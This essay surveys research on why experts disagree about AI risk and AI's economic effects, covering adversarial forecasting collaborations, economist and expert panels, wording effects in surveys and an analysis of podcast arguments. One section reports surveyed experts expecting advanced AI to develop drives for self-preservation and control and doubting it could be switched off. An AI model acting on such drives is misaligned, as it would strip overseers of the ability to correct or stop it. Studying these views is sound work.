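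That question changed both the deadline and the outcomes, so we can't be sure which change brought the groups together. The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics said 1% and the concerned group 32%, a wider gap in percentage points than for existential catastrophe. Counting more kinds of disaster therefore doesn't seem to produce agreement about this century, and the longer deadline probably explains most of the agreement on the earlier question. The sceptics spread their 30% fairly evenly over the thousand years, and a perfectly even spread would put only about 2 percentage points of it before 2100.

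For this reason, people on opposite sides of some public arguments about AI risk may not actually disagree. The typical sceptic in this study believed both that "there is a serious chance that AI will go terribly for humanity" and that "AI almost certainly won't cause an existential catastrophe this century", although the two claims sound opposed.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, had assumed that people who worry less about AI expect us to make it safe. She thought the result pointed to many of the same precautions for both groups, with less urgency for the sceptics. But much of the debate is about urgency. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 can support safety research today and still see no reason for a pause. It's also hard to know how much to trust a forecast for the year 3000, as many of the participants said themselves, because most of the evidence on forecasting skill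 covers questions that resolve within two years.

### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from past cases in which a more intelligent species appeared, such as the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

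The choice of starting point can greatly change an estimate of risk. If five things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 3%. The risk is about 97% if humanity's survival instead depends on five things all going right, each with a 50% chance. The sceptics mostly used the first structure and left the second out of their summaries.

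Karger thinks there is significant evidence for both the third explanation and this fourth one. The correlation between people's forecasts for AI, biological and nuclear risks fits the fourth, since a general belief that the world is fragile would raise all three. But the evidence from the 2023 project is mostly the researchers' interpretation of the discussions. One commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If not, the difference isn't one of general worldview. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples to use.

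A third commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good track records is strong evidence against it. This reply is less convincing because the same people badly underestimated AI progress. Their track records come mainly from short-range questions about geopolitics, and the tournament found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views on long-term risk.

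### What the headline numbers leave out

One main disagreement was over how well society would respond to dangerous AI. A sceptic complained that experts underestimate the guardrails people will put in place, while a concerned participant called the leading labs "reckless". An unconditional forecast depends on these expectations but doesn't show them.

Disagreement about how society will respond can't plausibly explain the whole gap, though. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% if society responds badly and zero if it responds well, and gives a bad response an 80% chance. The overall risk is then 20%. A sceptic who accepted the same 25% would have to give a bad response less than a 0.5% chance to reach 0.12%. Hardly anyone trusts governments and companies that much, so the sceptics must also have thought that AI was less dangerous in itself, or that it would become dangerous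 much later.

The study cannot cleanly separate these. Some of its candidate cruxes were about society's response, such as a six-month pause, which the concerned group gave a median chance of 5% and the sceptics 3%. But the forecasts that assume such a response are conditional, not causal, so they don't isolate its effect.

The forecasts are also a poor guide to what the participants wanted done. Many of the sceptics thought their own numbers were worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote, and another objected to the label because they too were concerned about risk. One participant wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'", and that "there should be no difference in the policy response".

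By the threshold rule, the participant is right about any measure worth taking at a 1% risk, which probably includes most testing and oversight, but not about measures that make sense only above 10%, such as a very long and expensive pause. The remark also came from only one person, and the others may not have agreed. Still, a newspaper that reported this view as "AI sceptic puts risk at 1%" would mislead readers about which policies the participant supports.

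### Selection, small numbers and old forecasts

The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the large gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Choosing them this way may also have made persuasion look harder than it is. The sceptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they heard arguments about AI risk from people paid to be convincing, and had still given forecasts below 1%. Anyone easily persuaded by those arguments would probably not have qualified as a sceptic.

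With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so the concerned group's median may have fallen from 25% to 20% because one or two people in the middle changed their minds. The figures for individual cruxes are just as sensitive to one or two people's forecasts.

The forecasts are also three and a half years old. People made them in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, and AI has since done things that many forecasters thought were a decade away. The 0.12% and 20% figures come from 22 people in spring 2023, so it would be a mistake to quote them as what sceptics and worried experts believe now. The finding that intelligent people can understand each other and still disagree will probably hold up better than the numbers.

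### Other adversarial collaborations

The institute asks whether a similar project on another subject would have ended the same way. The best available comparison is *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), a survey of academics who had worked with their opponents on experiments, mostly in psychology and economics. Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. About 34% of respondents reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

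Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. One participant said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

The people in the AI project changed their minds more often, by a crude count. Leaving out the typo, 15 of the 22 ended with a different forecast. But forecasters can record small changes, such as one concerned participant's move from 21% to 18%, that an academic would probably not call an update. Several of the forecasters were also reacting to the news.

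The academics also had an advantage because they could run an experiment and see the result, whereas the AI forecasters could agree on a question but had to wait until 2030 for the answer. If even researchers who share a laboratory and a data set rarely abandon their theories, it isn't surprising that the AI forecasters held roughly the same views after eight weeks of discussion.

The survey probably makes adversarial collaboration look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project and was reporting on their own open-mindedness. Tetlock also helped write the survey and the AI study, and has promoted such projects for years.

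Isch and colleagues observe that some scientific conflicts are only apparent, because researchers use the same word for different things without checking. Where the conflict was real, the experiments often produced a conditional answer. One participant said the studies had shown when their own intuition holds and when a collaborator's does. An arbiter thought both sides were usually "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed list of the conditions under which a catastrophe is likely. The 2023 participants started such a list, but they considered each condition separately.

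## Surveys that ask about forecasts and policies separately

Researchers can use an adversarial collaboration to examine a disagreement closely, but only among a few people. With a survey, they can put the same questions to hundreds. If they ask separately about predictions, conditional claims and recommendations, they can also see which ones respondents disagree about.

The best example so far is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which covers the American economy. The paper argues that debates about AI's economic effects often merge three questions: how capable AI will become, what capable AI would do to the economy, and which policies would be the best response. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers put all three questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of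 the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

| What people gave | Example | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | Economic growth in 2050 | Predictive |
| Odds of each scenario | Chance that AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid | Predictive |
| Forecast under each scenario | Growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Conditional |
| Effect of a policy | How much a job guarantee would change growth | Causal forecast |
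| Odds of adoption | Chance that the US adopts a job guarantee by the end of 2026 | Predictive |
| Support | Whether the US should adopt one | Normative |

### What the economists expect

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not companies use it. Under slow progress, it can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it.

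On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent level | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

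These changes would be large but not unprecedented. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist expects annual growth far below the 30% that some writers on AI discuss. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or an ageing population, to hold growth back.

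The economists were very uncertain about growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress. The median economist's 80% range ran from 1% to 7%, and the AI experts' median forecast was 5.3%.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would lead to around 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress. The economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62% in early 2026 by 7 percentage points under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million of America's 270 million adults, which the researchers round down. They acknowledge that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of faster progress.

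Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and just two belonged to the group of famous economists the researchers had hoped to include. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location barely changed the results, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who responded.

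### Pace or effects?

If one economist forecasts 2% growth and another 3%, they may disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what effects the same AI would have. The economist Tom Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress.

To test this, they broke down the variance of the forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the variance of the result into four parts:

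- doubt about effects, because each person is unsure how the economy would do under a given scenario
- disagreement about effects, because people expect different results under the same scenario
- doubt about pace, because each person is unsure which scenario will happen
- disagreement about pace, because people give the scenarios different odds

Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Slow and moderate progress count as one scenario in this example because the survey collected full ranges only for the overall forecast and for rapid progress.

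| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Each forecaster's weight in a scenario is proportional to the chance they gave that scenario. A therefore gets four times B's weight under rapid progress, and the pooled growth forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. Without rapid progress, the pooled forecast is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.

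Doubt about effects is the average of the forecasters' own variances:

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47

Disagreement about effects is the average squared distance between each person's expected growth and the pooled figure for the same scenario:

0.25 × (0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.24² + 0.6 × 0.16²) ≈ 0.19

We can isolate disagreement about pace by giving both forecasters the pooled growth figures, so that only their odds differ. A would then expect overall growth of 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24 ≈ 4.38%, and B would expect 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.9 × 2.24 ≈ 2.78%. The variance of these two expectations is about 0.65.

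Doubt about pace depends on the 5.36-point gap between the two pooled figures and on how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen:

5.36² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9)/2 ≈ 4.74

The total is about 6.05. The table compares the shares in this example with those for the real economists.

| Source of variance | Invented example | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Labour force participation in 2050 |
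|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about effects | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Doubt about pace | 78.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A and B disagree mainly about pace, as Cunningham would expect, but the real economists disagree almost entirely about effects. Effects account for 16.1 of the 16.4 points of their disagreement over growth in 2030. The other groups show the same pattern as the economists.

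A simpler comparison also supports this. Economists who gave rapid AI progress above-median odds forecast 2.6% growth in 2030, while the rest forecast 2.2%. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first forecast 3.3% and the second 3.5%. So the economists who thought rapid progress was more likely didn't expect it to produce much more growth than the others did.

Combining slow and moderate progress hides some disagreement about pace. Economists differed a lot over how likely slow progress was, with a quarter giving it less than 17% and another quarter more than 60%, and the method counts the results of this as disagreement about effects. Correcting this would probably move only about one percentage point of the total variance from effects to pace, because the typical growth forecasts for 2030 were close, at 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress.

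Two people might also imagine different AI systems when they read the same description of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues concede that some disagreement about pace would then look like disagreement about effects. They think the problem is limited because people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

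A more important limitation is that disagreement about pace can't matter much if everyone expects rapid progress to make little difference. The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would raise growth in 2030 by only about one percentage point. Disagreement about pace grows with the square of that increase, so if the economists had expected ten points and given the same odds, it would have been about a hundred times as large and would have exceeded the disagreement about effects.

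Cunningham's view might therefore be right about people who agree that very capable AI would transform the economy, since their main dispute could well be over when it will arrive. The economists in this survey disagree about whether it would have that effect. Karger and colleagues also say that their sample and scenarios may leave out the most extreme expectations in the AI industry.

About 84% of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2030 comes from each person's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between people. A chart of such forecasts may therefore make people look like opposing camps when most of them are just unsure. But when the AI experts forecast labour force participation in 2050, disagreement made up 62% of the variance, and nearly all of it was about effects.

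### Do forecasts explain policy preferences?

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman claimed that disinterested people disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, rather than because their basic values differ. For example, he argued that supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want workers to earn a living wage, but disagree about whether a legal minimum would help. If he was right, better economics should eventually settle most disputes over economic policy.

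In a paper published in 1998, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba tested this idea by surveying specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities. The economists gave their positions on policy proposals and their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how much a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment. They also described their values, including how they weigh efficiency against equality. Their policy positions correlated more strongly with their values than with their estimates.

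That is evidence against Friedman's view but doesn't refute it. An estimate of one quantity is only part of what someone predicts about a policy, so a survey that covers a few quantities will understate how much predictions matter. On the other hand, if people's values influence their estimates, some of the apparent effect of predictions is an effect of values.

The 2026 survey allows a rougher test. The table shows the economists' support for each policy and their median forecasts of how it would change growth and labour force participation in 2030, in percentage points.

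| Policy | Growth | Participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on electricity for large AI operations | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
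| A guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The predicted effects explain some of this. Retraining is the only policy that economists expect to increase both growth and participation, and it is their favourite. They expect a basic income to drive people out of work, and most don't support it.

But the predicted effects leave much of economists' support for these policies unexplained. The job guarantee has the largest predicted benefit for participation but the least support. Economists expect neither unemployment insurance nor the electricity tax to change growth or participation, yet twice as many favour the insurance as the tax.

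Differences in forecasts also can't explain most of the gap between economists and the public over the job guarantee. The public expects the guarantee to raise participation by 2 points, while economists expect 1. But superforecasters expect 1.7 points, close to the public's figure, and only 28.9% of them support the guarantee. Karger and colleagues say the gap in policy preferences is out of proportion to the differences in economic forecasts.

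The remainder may reflect values, such as how much people care about security compared with efficiency, but it could also reflect predictions that the table leaves out. Some economists dismissed guaranteed jobs as "expensive make-work", which is partly a forecast about what the workers would produce. Others supported unemployment insurance because they expected it to stabilize society. Neither growth nor participation shows how many families would fall into poverty, or whether officials would run a programme badly.

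To find out how much values matter, researchers would have to ask people about their values directly, as Fuchs and his co-authors did, and compare each person's support for a policy with that person's forecasts. They could also ask whether people would support the policy under each scenario. Someone who opposes a basic income today might want one if AI took most jobs, in which case their opposition depends on a forecast.

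The survey clearly separates what people want from what they expect governments to do. 71.8% of economists supported retraining, but their median estimate of the chance that the US would adopt such a policy by the end of 2026 was only 10%. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, which isn't the same as wanting one.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project on AI that the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. Since June 2025, the panel, known as LEAP, has collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and the public.

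On questions where people gave a range, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts and disagreement among experts for 51%. Disagreement accounted for a larger share than in the economists' growth forecasts, possibly because LEAP's questions cover newer things, such as self-driving taxis and drugs discovered by AI, which have no long history to base forecasts on.

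The experts' professions explained little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. The sharp disagreements were between individuals. One expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

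We can settle some of these disputes by waiting. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030. At least three quarters of the panel put the chance at 50% or less. AI solved one in 2026, but that is weak evidence of how quickly companies will put such abilities to use.

LEAP members answered a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026, which provides a check on its results. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the median among economists in the main survey. Yet both groups' median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5%. This fits the finding that economists' beliefs about the pace of AI progress have little influence on their growth forecasts, though it compares different people and so doesn't show how any individual would respond to faster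 progress.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, LEAP members forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median expert forecasts:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
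|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The expected rate of progress makes a big difference to these risk estimates, though not to the growth forecasts. Two people who accepted both figures for 2100 could report overall risks of 3% and 8% just because they expected different rates.

But disagreement about the pace of progress can't explain the widest gaps. Anyone who accepts these medians, and thinks the risk under moderate progress falls between them, must put the overall risk between 2% and 10%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the typical sceptic gave 0.12% and the typical concerned participant gave 20%. They were forecasting existential catastrophe, a narrower outcome, so the concerned group's figure is even further from the panel's range than it looks.

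Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

A later survey of the panel covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

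Suppose someone accepts both sets of forecasts and treats them as causal, which they aren't quite. Rapid progress then adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people at today's population, or 64 million expected deaths. If it also prevents 1.15 million deaths from these diseases every year from 2050 to 2100, it saves about 57 million lives. The two totals are nearly equal, but this crude count leaves out every other benefit and assumes that the catastrophe kills only the minimum 800 million. One person might reasonably favour slowing down because such a disaster could also destroy civilization, while another might give priority to people who are certain to die of disease without better medicine.

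The panel has also forecast policy. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast is not evidence that the experts would approve or disapprove of such a restriction.

### Tools or agents?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on risk. Two thirds were academic researchers, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to cluster into two outlooks.

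People who held the view Field calls "AI as controllable tool" tended to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it.

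In this survey, forecasts were correlated with policy preferences. People may oppose AGI because they doubt that anyone could switch it off, or wanting AGI may make them more likely to believe that someone could. Field's correlations fit both explanations.

Some of the statements combine a forecast with a recommendation. One example, which 42% agreed with, is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Someone who disagreed might expect AGI soon, or might expect it in 50 years and still think it deserves attention now.

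The totals show that people often separate forecasts from policies. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, and many of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration also found their own low estimates worrying.

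Field emphasizes that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts.

Teaching the concepts might help people argue more clearly, but it seems less likely to change their conclusions. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so concern may cause familiarity instead of the other way round. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could list the main arguments for concern but still put the risk at about 0.1%. People can also know an idea without knowing the technical term for it. Even Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, were unknown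 to 41% of Field's experts or known to them only by name.

The sample was small, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. The results for safety researchers come from roughly ten people, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship.

### How wording changes the answers

Different wordings can make people seem to disagree when they don't. The clearest examples come from AI Impacts surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same question about every *occupation*. The table shows the year by which each group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

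| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for automating every occupation was about 70 to 100 years later than the date for automating every task. It should have been about the same or earlier, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. A newspaper that quoted the 2023 date for tasks could report that experts expect full automation within a few decades, while one that quoted the date for occupations could put it in the next century.

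The wording affected estimates of risk too. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% when AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10% when AI Impacts asked for the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way the outcome could happen, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from any cause. The more specific question probably made the danger easier to imagine.

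The forecasts in these surveys are now out of date because AI has advanced so much since 2023, but newer surveys have problems with wording too. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress.

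Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best single estimate of the percentage is then

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

if the researchers score answers by squared error, as they did. If the researchers used the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. Neither is the 23% that readers want to know.

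Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that others did too, since the full text ran to three and a half pages. We therefore can't be sure what the 23% means. The researchers corrected their report but defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal's solution is to ask respondents both what they believe and how they expect the panel to vote, so that researchers learn their beliefs and can still score the forecast.

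The economic survey has a milder version of the same problem. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so the economists' 14% is the chance that a panel would choose "rapid", which is slightly different from the chance that progress will be rapid. Someone who thought the panel might get it wrong would usually give an unlikely scenario a higher probability than they believed it had.

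A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the "slow" scenario was too ambitious. It included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents who expected less progress had no option to choose. That may have made faster progress seem more normal. The scenario no longer looks ambitious for software, though, because leading AI systems in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

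Asking the same people the same question twice at least rules out wording as the cause of any change in their forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP members again answered a question from the panel's first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040.

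## Sorting the premises of opposing arguments

A survey covers only the questions that researchers think to ask, but researchers can also sort the steps in arguments that people have already made in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews scientists, executives and writers, usually for two or three hours. They published a first version in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in September 2026.

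They sort premises into five types. Most of the examples below come from two guests who disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the danger, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks they can't.

| Type of premise | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures (LeCun) |
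| Forecast | What will happen | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves (Yampolskiy) |
| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI systems, as a filter blocks spam (LeCun) |
| Definitional | What a term covers | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | What is desirable | Human extinction would be bad |

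Forecast premises are predictive claims, and evaluative premises are normative ones. Causal premises are close to conditional claims, even when the speaker uses "will", as LeCun does when discussing the assistant.

### From an interview to a root divergence

At each main stage, two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, do the same task separately. A GPT model then compares their answers and produces a final version.

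The models first extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises that support them, and add any premises the argument needs but the guest left unstated. Yampolskiy, for example, argued that guaranteeing the safety of superintelligence would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The method assumes that speakers mean their arguments to be coherent, so if a guest goes straight from a fact to a recommendation, the step that Hume complained about, the models add the missing value judgment. About 76% of the 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise.

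The models then label each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Koçak and colleagues chose existential risk, jobs and human relationships for closer study. Within each topic, the models compare every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, even if the two guests never met. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions give 9,222 pairs. The researchers left out 40 of these because both conclusions came from the same guest.

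For each remaining pair, the models check whether one speaker could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same thing. A root divergence doesn't depend on any other, while a derivative divergence would disappear if its root were resolved. Suppose two people disagree about pausing AI development only because one expects AI to stay under human control and the other doesn't. Their disagreement about control is the root, and their disagreement about the pause is derivative. If instead they would still disagree about the pause after agreeing about control, because one cares more about the medicines it would delay, that difference is a second root.

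### Altman and Dalio on jobs

One of the pairs on jobs is Sam Altman, on the optimistic side, and Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater. Dalio told Fridman that automation is a force for good but also displaces workers and widens the wealth gap, which the country should treat as an emergency. Both men think AI will eliminate jobs. The models found four sources of their disagreement.

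| Question | Type |
|---|---|
| Will the gains from AI go mostly to a few people? | Causal |
| Will the job market correct itself without new policies? | Causal |
| Is the transition desirable, given what it costs in stability? | Evaluative |
| If the transition is good on average, does that justify policy action? | Evaluative |

Koçak and colleagues presume that evidence can resolve the causal questions, while the evaluative ones need negotiation. Either kind can be the root of a disagreement. In an invented example, AI makes 90 of every 100 workers better off by $5,000 a year and the other ten worse off by $20,000 a year, for an average gain of $2,500. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the government should tax the winners to compensate the losers. But if one of them opposes compensation only because they expect the ten to find equally good jobs within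 a year, the dispute is derivative and should end once both know what happened to the ten.

News reports rarely sort the premises of a disagreement this way. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* that Altman would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history" if he were graduating from college now, even though "some classes of jobs will totally go away". A month later, Fortune (2025) reported Dalio's prediction that AI and humanoid robots will benefit the top 1% to 10% of people far more than everyone else, and that the resulting inequality will "necessitate" a redistribution policy. Someone could accept both Altman's optimism about graduates and Dalio's forecast about inequality, even though the two men sound like opponents. The word "necessitate" also makes a recommendation sound like part of the forecast. The recommendation follows only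 if we add the evaluative premise that so much inequality is unacceptable, which the report doesn't state.

### What opponents disagree about

The table shows the average share of each type of root divergence among pairs that disagreed. As a baseline, the figures in brackets give each type's share of all the premises in the two arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the two figures would be about the same.

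| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Causal | 40.2% (28.7%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |

Forecast and causal premises make up about two thirds of the roots on existential risk and 86% on jobs. Guests cite many current facts but seldom disagree about them. On these two topics, they also disagree about values less often than the baseline would suggest. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues point out that this fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration,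 where the disputes were also mostly about forecasts and causes.

On existential risk, evaluative premises make up 16.0% of all divergences but only 11.1% of root divergences, so a fair number of the disputes about values derive from other disagreements. This fits the threshold rule, under which different forecasts can lead to different policies.

The 11.1% is the average share of a pair's root disagreements that are evaluative. For Altman and Dalio, that share is half. Values can therefore matter in more than one dispute in nine. Pairs on existential risk averaged between two and three divergences. If every pair had exactly two root disagreements, at most one of them evaluative, an average of 11.1% would mean that 22% of pairs had a root disagreement about values.

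Values seem to matter more in arguments about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that people need from each other, but he didn't dispute results like Kuyda's. All three differences between their arguments were about values.

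Evaluative premises made up 33.4% of divergences on relationships, compared with 16.0% on existential risk and 8.6% on jobs. But guests who discuss relationships also bring up values more often. The relationships figure is 7.8 percentage points above the baseline of 25.7% (95% confidence interval −4.8 to +20.6), so the difference could easily be chance.

That increase would have been highly significant under a simpler test (p = 0.0006), but that test treats the 255 pairs as independent. The pairs contain only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, so each conclusion appears in about seven to ten pairs on average, and one guest with an unusual argument can affect many of them. Koçak and colleagues therefore resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs, which gives a wider interval that reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

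Listeners often have to guess the values behind an argument. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts and 9% of their factual premises. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers consider these values self-evident, perhaps wrongly. Few listeners will dispute that extinction is bad, but someone who warns that AI will take away people's work may not realize that others would be glad to stop working.

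### Opponents who don't contradict each other

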